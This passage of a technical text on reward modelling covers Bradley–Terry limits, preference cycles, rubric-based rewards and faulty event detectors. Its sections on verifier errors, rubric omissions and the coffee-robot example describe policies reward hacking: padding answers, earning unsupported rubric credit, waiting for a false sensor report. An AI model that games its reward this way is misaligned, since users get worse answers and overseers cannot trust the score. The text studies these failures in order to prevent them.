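A language model first turns the prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a representation φ(*x*, *y*), a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. A small final layer turns this list into one score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers *y* to another answer *y*′:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

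Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the answer that the annotator chose and *y*⁻ is the other one. If two answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 when they do and 1.31 when they don't.

Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores of *n* answers contain *n* − 1 free numbers. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a full record of how often each answer beats each of the others has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For ten answers that is 45 numbers, and the model has to derive all of them from nine. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), so the model must predict that A beats C 78% of the time. The single score is a language bias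 because a bigger network may find better scores, but it can't combine those two figures with any other prediction for A and C.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same restriction because it uses the same formula, with a score calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

### Norms that depend on the other options

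Fang and colleagues explain that the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to three or more options assumes that the relative chance of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who violates this assumption when choosing from a fruit basket. If one apple is left, the guest politely takes nothing, but if there are two, the guest takes one. The first choice requires "nothing" to score higher than "an apple", and the second requires the reverse, so no pair of scores fits both.

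The conflict disappears if the prompt lists what is in the basket, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. "Take an apple" can then score low when the prompt lists one apple and high when it lists two.

This doesn't help when the relevant options are the other answers the chatbot could have given, since the prompt doesn't list those. For example, an answer violates the norm "don't give the bluntest of the available answers" only if no blunter one is available. The training data don't reveal such norms either, because annotators see two answers at a time and the data never record what they would have chosen from three.

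### A cycle of three answers

Annotators with consistent preferences can produce a cycle when a designer pools their choices. Suppose one third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) analyse a cycle with these numbers in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of ln 2. To reproduce all three majorities, the scores would have to satisfy

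$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 3\ln 2 \approx 2.08$$

But the left side is always zero, so no scores can do this. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, because each has the same record of one win and one loss by the same margin. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its extra loss on each pair, compared with a model that knows the true probabilities, is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

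The learned norm ranks the three answers equally. The designer gets no warning, because annotators who chose at random would have produced the same scores and average training loss of 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

### What the representation discards and what no score can reconcile

A reward model can also fit badly because its representation gives different answers the same list of numbers, which forces them to have the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

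$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\varphi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\varphi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here 𝓛\* is the loss of a model that knows every true probability, *p̄* is the true probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other, and Δ*r* is the difference between their scores. *p̃*_φ is the average of *p̄* over all the pairs that the representation can't tell apart. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was 0.057 for the cycle. The embedding loss comes from information the representation discards. With the best available scores, the agreement cost is the loss from preferences that no scores can reconcile.

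Suppose the representation can't distinguish A from C. B beats A a third of the time and C two thirds of the time, which averages to a half. A against C also averages to a half, because the representation can't tell which is which. Equal scores match these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. A representation that distinguishes all three answers removes the embedding loss but exposes the cycle:

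| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats A and C as the same answer | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

A richer representation generally averages over fewer pairs, so it discards less, but it may expose disagreements that form cycles, which the averaging had hidden. If it keeps every distinction that the poorer one makes, the model can still express every score it could before, so the lowest possible total of embedding loss and agreement cost can't rise. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the richest representation can be suboptimal therefore seems too strong for a model that finds the best scores.

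The split assumes unlimited data and comparisons between answers drawn independently from the same distribution. The analysis also assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. Dong and colleagues use two further assumptions to show that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions. The first is that each richer representation keeps all earlier distinctions, and the second is that the model's prediction for a pair is never more extreme than *p̃*_φ. They call the second assumption mild, but the best fit can violate it, as it does in an example below.

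Experiments tested the theory on simulated annotators of several types and on three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). As the dimension of the representation increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. In the simulations, larger representations kept every distinction the smaller ones made, so any rise in the total at higher dimensions needs another explanation, such as gradient descent stopping before it reached the best scores. Only MT-Bench consists of chatbot answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about how much cycles matter in ordinary RLHF.

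Another simulation ran ten rounds that alternated between fitting the reward and shifting the mix of answers towards high-scoring ones. The total excess loss rose over the rounds, so training doesn't automatically settle on a good balance, although part of the rise may come from the changing mix of answers.

A poor representation can reverse a unanimous preference as well as blur distinctions. Suppose the score is a weight times an answer's length, and everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a 10-word one and prefers either to a 1,000-word one. The longest answer dominates the loss, so the model learns a negative weight and scores the 10-word answer highest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that such reversals can occur with Bradley–Terry and many similar losses when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work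 extended the result to richer models.

### Which ranking the scores express

Annotators may disagree for reasons that are not in the reward model's input, such as their income or how they read the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these reasons hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can score each answer independently of the others.

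Halpern and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that, at the lowest loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted average, so of two answers, the one with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and there are three candidate answers, one frank, one gentle and one vague. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other forty percent rank the gentle answer first, the vague one second and the frank one last.

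| Answer | Against frank | Against gentle | Against vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer the frank answer to each of the others, but the fitted model gives the gentle one the highest score. It predicts that gentle beats frank 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. It also predicts that frank beats vague 78% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, which breaks Dong and colleagues' last condition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known weakness of Borda that it can fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

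If nobody had written a vague answer, the frank answer would have scored higher than the gentle one. So a single score can't express a norm that depends on the other options, but the norm it expresses still depends on which answers the annotators compared. Processing the votes differently can also change the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts the frank answer first.

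Near-duplicates have a similar effect. In the three-answer cycle, every answer has a Borda count of 50%. Adding a close copy of B gives A two rivals that it usually beats, so A's count rises to 56% and it comes first. This could easily happen in practice, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If B and its copy share B's original weight, the three-way tie returns. But the designer must first decide how to measure the similarity of two answers, and that choice becomes part of the norm.

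The Borda ranking can also depart from average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters greatly to a few. With invented utilities:

| Answer | Utility to the 80% with high incomes | Utility to the 20% with low incomes | Average utility | Share who prefer it |
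|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The model scores the answer without the grant higher by ln 4 (about 1.4). No other way of processing these votes could reveal the mistake, because the split would still be 80 to 20 if the low-income students cared only slightly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind. That ranking does match the Borda ranking in some cases, such as when hidden context adds independent noise with the same bell-shaped distribution to every answer's utility. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences isn't always bad, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

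Collecting more information from each annotator can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out which types of annotator exist and how common each is. A designer could then choose how much weight to give each type. Response times may also give some information about how strong a preference is.

### What the comparisons leave out

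In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that Bradley–Terry fits a set of preferences if and only if one could produce them by independently drawing the winning answers from one distribution and the losing answers from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers.

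Designers can satisfy this condition by pairing answers from a good source with answers from a bad one, but the reward model then learns whatever distinguishes the two sources. If the good source's answers are also longer, length becomes part of the learned norm, just as urgency stood in for consent. When the condition fails, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often.

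Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that distorted rankings can arise even when annotators agree about what is good. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in value multiplied by the attention that annotators pay to it, plus any default bias. Take three answers worth 2, 1 and 0. If the flaw in the worst answer is obvious next to the middle one, while the best answer's advantages are easy to miss, annotators might choose as follows:

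| Comparison | Share who choose the better answer |
|---|---|
| Best against middle | 60% |
| Best against worst | 60% |
| Middle against worst | 88% |

The majority is right in every comparison, but the fitted scores rank the middle answer first. The figures are close to those in the poem example, where the cause was disagreement. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate true value from attention and bias, so collecting more of them won't correct the ranking. A 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is subtly misleading and few annotators noticed.

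Xing also looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise but no real cycles (*p* = 0.008).

So the cycles are probably real, but their effect is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best single scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, while the three-answer cycle loses 0.082 bits, about 60 times as much. However, Xing scores whole models, not individual answers. Averaging over prompts can cancel out cycles among the answers to a particular question, or create cycles that no single question has.

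### Languages richer than one score

A general preference model gives each answer a vector and calculates the log-odds of a choice from both vectors together. The only requirement is that swapping the answers reverses the sign. Two coordinates are enough to show how this works:

$$s(y,y') = u_y v_{y'} - v_y u_{y'}$$

If *v* is 1 for every answer, this reduces to *u*_y − *u*_y′, the ordinary difference between scores, so the new language includes the old one. It also includes the three-answer cycle. If the answers are evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of about 0.89, each one beats the next with log-odds of ln 2.

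*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that a model of this kind, built on the small language model Gemma-2B, predicted cyclic preferences better than a Bradley–Terry model with the same base. This shows that the extra vocabulary helps when the data contain cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain enough cycles for it to matter. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a single score can express and a cyclic part.

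When preferences form a cycle, the policy has no best answer to learn. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a policy to give answers that people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the three-answer cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. In the poem example, it always gives the frank answer, which beats both other answers. In the grant example, it still leaves out the grant, because the votes don't record how much anyone cares.

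Halpern and colleagues compare methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the policy achieves. They report that when annotators' choices closely track their utilities, Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible with one anonymous comparison per annotator, while maximising a Bradley–Terry reward can have at least twice that distortion.

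A reward model can instead learn a probability distribution over scores for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of this approach under particular assumptions about the distributions. A hypothesis language of such distributions can express some cyclic preferences. If A's score is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

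Siththaranjan and colleagues tested score distributions on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They did not tell the model which criterion applied to each comparison. They measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

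| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range. This rule penalises a helpful but harmful answer, which has a wide range because the two kinds of annotation conflict. It would also penalise answers that are controversial for other reasons, including some that a designer might want the chatbot to give.

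Distributions, unlike single scores, can also show a designer signs of hidden context. In another version of the method, which used bell curves, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness alone and 77% when it trained on harmlessness alone, but only 53% when it trained on a mix of the two.

### The case for keeping one score

A single score is easier to use because a designer can sort any number of answers by it, and standard reinforcement learning can maximise it directly. The Chatbot Arena result suggests that a single score's inability to represent cycles may reduce accuracy only slightly. If the larger problem is that people care to different degrees or don't notice a flaw, a general preference model trained on the same votes wouldn't solve it.

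Designers can also exclude cycles deliberately, as a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly revises its answer to one that most annotators prefer. In the three-answer cycle, it would go from A to C to B and back to A endlessly. Giving each answer a single score prevents this, just as linear weights prevent the contradictory rankings that GenEth's principle produced. But the scores may still settle a disagreement in a way that most annotators would reject, as they do for the poem.

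A designer who gives each answer one score can check for cycles that the score can't represent by collecting repeated votes on a few sets of three answers and adding up the log-odds around each loop. For a cycle as strong as the one in the example, about 30 votes on each pair would put the sum three standard errors from zero. Weaker cycles would need many more votes, and the test doesn't work with only one or two votes on each pair.

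## Reward models built from written criteria

When an ordinary reward model gives a chatbot's answer a low score, nobody can read the reason from the model, because its internal features have no names. Many developers therefore build the score from a rubric, a list of written, weighted criteria for a good answer. A language model called the verifier judges whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets, and the chatbot is trained to maximise it. Usually each prompt has its own rubric, written by an expert or by another language model.

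A rubric is a much smaller hypothesis language than a neural network, because the reward can depend only on the listed criteria. It still gives each answer a single score, so it can't express cyclic preferences either.

### Scoring two answers by hand

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

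Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid, and the answer earns that weight by avoiding it.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a fever. One answer covers home care at length, and the other just tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor now.

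| Criterion | Weight | Long answer earns | Short answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions fluids | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | 4 | 4 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 16, so the long answer scores 11/16 = 0.69 and the short one 9/16 = 0.56. The long answer ranks higher even though it leaves out the most important advice. The language can already express the right ranking, so the designer only needs to change the weights. Raising the first weight to 8 gives the long answer 11/19 = 0.58 and the short one 12/19 = 0.63.

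Some other norms can't be expressed with any choice of weights. Suppose an answer about a painkiller deserves credit only if it gives both the dose and the daily maximum. Adding the dose alone must then leave the reward unchanged, so the dose has a weight of zero. The daily maximum has a weight of zero for the same reason, so an answer with both earns nothing. The designer can avoid this by writing one criterion that requires both, but then the verifier has to check both parts.

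### Why designers write criteria

An early form of this approach came from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred the ones that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting such a mistake in human labels often means collecting new ones.

They instead wrote yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the training reward is

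$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{ordinary}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where φᵢ is one of these probabilities and *R*_ordinary comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The weights come from about 6,700 prompts with four artificial answers each, which a written policy ranks from ideal to unacceptable. Each type of request has only about 20 features, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Some features are products of several probabilities. An ideal refusal, for example, has to decline the request and avoid judging the user. This language can therefore express some requirements that must hold together, as the painkiller norm does.

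In the human evaluation, the rules gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. The F1 score combines the two middle columns:

| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Doesn't refuse safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused too often. The rules also needed a good grader. Of the models Mu and colleagues tried as graders, the smallest judged 44% of propositions correctly and the largest 94%. Because the total reward still includes the ordinary reward model's score, it can depend on anything that model has learned, whether or not a rule mentions it.

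Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give readability and control as two of the main reasons for using rubrics. A designer can read a criterion, change its weight or delete it without collecting new comparisons. Omitting a criterion doesn't restrict what can be learned in the way that omitting a predicate from an ILP language does. Without the predicate `urgent`, no learned rule can make urgency a reason for anything, whereas a policy trained on a rubric that omits flattery can still flatter the user whenever that helps it meet another criterion, because the reward neither favors nor penalizes flattery itself.

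### Reward models with ten named attributes

A designer can also keep the neural network and force its reward through a short list of named attributes. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One part of the network scores an answer *y* on each attribute, and another part reads only the prompt *x* and decides how much each attribute matters:

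$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

The weights can change from prompt to prompt, so verbosity could count in a response's favour when the prompt asks for a bedtime story and against it when the prompt asks for a phone number. GenEth can't do this because its duties have a fixed direction. For any one prompt, though, the reward is still a weighted sum, so it can't make concision count only when the answer is correct.

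How much accuracy this restriction costs is unknown, because Laguna and colleagues don't compare their model with an unrestricted one. They compare different ways of choosing which attribute labels to collect, and find that the best one teaches the attributes faster while predicting preferences about equally well. Their data couldn't have revealed the cost anyway. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled the attributes, and the researchers then calculated the preferences as a weighted sum of those labels, so the correct norm was in the hypothesis space by construction. A real test would need people's own preferences, which might depend on an eleventh attribute such as humour. (An attribute's score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which a later section covers.)

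### Verifier errors

A policy trained on a rubric may learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate two causes: a verifier that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. In each subject they trained once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used in training.

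Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just begun to credit all three judges rejected. For example, if the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the share is 65%.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
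| Medicine | weak | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | strong | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | weak | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | strong | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak verifier, the panel judged that most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was missing from its answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in such unsupported credit. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept most of its gains to the end.

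The figures for the strong verifier may overstate its errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on other answers, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The weak verifier agreed with the experts less well than any other grader did. A fixed rate of panel mistakes also wouldn't explain why its rejected share kept rising.

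In 36% of the 53,447 cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, although the instructions required all of them. In another 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in the rest it accepted a related or vaguer claim. The strong verifier made far fewer errors, but in nearly the same proportions. The designer's criterion that combines the painkiller's dose and daily maximum is the kind that verifiers often get wrong.

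Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned what the rubric required. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A designer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal anything the rubric omits.

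### Omissions from the rubric

To look for omissions, the researchers took the medical policy trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with the original model's. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what got worse:

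| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in their sample, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Some RubricHub criteria practically require padding. One medical rubric, about a common elbow injury in small children, gives credit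 for including the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and for using each of two synonyms at least twice.

Only the omissions are errors of the hypothesis language. When a verifier credits a requirement that an answer doesn't meet, the rubric has stated the norm correctly, and a better verifier would fix the reward without rewording the rubric. A reward machine has the same problem when its labelling function reports the wrong event. An omission remains even if the verifier is perfect. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If the rubric checks only the capital, this answer meets the same criteria as one without the mistake, so the two answers get the same score whatever the weights. For the same reason, the assault and the tattoo were indistinguishable once `consented` was removed.

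English can easily express the missing requirement, so the restriction comes from the list of criteria, not the language they are written in. Part of the reversal may not be a language error, because the rubrics did give some weight to avoiding errors and a designer could have increased it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this change but didn't test it.

The size of the reversal also depends on the instructions the judges had when they worked without the rubric. The judges were asked to rate concision and pay special attention to factual errors, which amounts to a short rubric that would favour the original model's shorter answers. The study had only one training run for each setting, and its evidence linking the type of criterion to longer answers is correlational.

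### Adding up criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on medical rubrics with several versions of the reward. "Coverage" is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" is its score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

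| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With groups, an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the fever example, one group could contain the doctor and aspirin criteria and another the three about home care. The long answer then earns 7/16 = 0.44 and the short one 9/16 = 0.56, so the short one wins even though the weights haven't changed. Grouping enlarges the language because it can express the painkiller norm as well as every ordinary weighted sum, which is the case where each group has one criterion.

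The incentive was visible before training. Inserting the name of a relevant item into an answer, with no analysis, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping removed the gain from inserting names, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, perhaps because the untrained model's answers rarely completed a group.

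In medicine, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria can't explain the whole decline, though they may explain some of the rest. Because the groups' scores are added together, a policy can still make up for failing one group by completing another. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11 points lost. Having a judge read the whole list and return one overall score worked about as well in medicine as the rewritten groups, but the judge then decides how the criteria combine, and the designer no longer has weights to read or change.

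The experiment also supports the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found, at least in medicine, where two other judges compared answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The two judges disagreed about science, and both strongly preferred the trained policy for writing.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the policy's answers to a prompt at that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. The idea is that a trick for satisfying one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer earns a reward every time.

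They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with a weaker verifier and checked the results with a stronger judge. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on a hard part of HealthBench, a medical test, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a test of questions about research. The biggest medical gain was 3 points, for the middle-sized model. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

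Dropout mostly slows the decline that follows a policy's best point. Without dropout, the largest model peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, higher than the later averages with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore work better, but finding it with the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as using the cheap verifier.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points.

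Dropout changes how training uses the language but doesn't expand what it can express. Any requirement missing from the full rubric is also missing from every part of it, so the answer that puts Paris in Asia would still get full marks.

### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* checks the written criteria for omissions before training begins. One language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious flaw. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then adds or rewrites criteria. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The process is much like counterexample-guided synthesis, but it uses a language model's judgment instead of a formal specification.

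Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model only described a possible flaw instead of writing an answer that contained it, accuracy was 71.7%. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This suggests the policies weren't just padding their answers, though the researchers call the results indirect evidence that reward hacking fell.

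These repairs enlarge the language, because the new criteria can separate answers that the old ones treated as identical. The rubrics hardly got longer (on one test, the average rose from 4.4 criteria to 4.7), so most of the change came from rewriting. The method can find only flaws that one model proposes and another detects, and a judging error could add a bad criterion. It also takes many model calls for each prompt.

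During training, a policy may discover a trick that nobody anticipated. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of criteria during training. Revising a criterion can enlarge the hypothesis language, while changing a weight only selects a different norm within it. Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a policy change together, the criteria may drift or the two may reinforce each other's mistakes. A designer who approved the original rubric would have to keep checking the revisions, because the policy may otherwise end up following criteria that no person has read.

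## What restricting the norm language leaves unrestricted

A system can misbehave even when its learner has acquired exactly the right norm in a form anyone can read. Suppose the norm forbids harm without consent. The system still needs a detector to report whether an action does harm and whether the person agreed, and a policy to choose what to do. Restricting the hypothesis language limits which rules can lead from `harms` and `consented` to a verdict. It doesn't make the detector accurate or limit the actions the policy can try.

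Designers can restrict the policy separately. A norm against speeding lowers a tram's score when it speeds in training, whereas a governor on the motor prevents speeding whatever the policy has learned. The grammar for Verma and colleagues' racing programs, for example, restricted the policy and not the norm.

### Faulty detection

Most methods for learning reward machines assume that the labelling function, which reports events, is always correct. Parac and colleagues show that even a good detector can mislead. In their example, an agent moves around a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cells. If the agent visited every cell once, the sensor would fire on average 1.98 times at a coffee machine and 1.06 times elsewhere. So when the sensor fires, the chance that a coffee machine is there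 is only 1.98/3.04, or 65%.

In the "ask before you take" machine, a single false report of `ask` puts the machine in the "asked" state, where it stays until the robot takes something. If false reports occur in 1% of steps, the machine reaches that state after 100 steps on average even if the robot never asks, and taking the cup then earns the full reward. The policy receives the machine's state as an input, so if finding the owner takes much longer than 100 steps, training will favour waiting for a false report, even though a person reading the machine would find nothing wrong with it.

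Missed events cause trouble earlier, while the machine is being learned. Suppose a robot asks before taking and a person judges this a success, but the detector misses the question, so the record contains only `take`. Another robot takes without asking, and the person judges that a failure. Its record also contains only `take`, so no machine can fit both records. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' learner has to fit every trace, so it fails even though the correct machine is in its hypothesis space, and the failure looks the same to the designer as one caused by a missing predicate.

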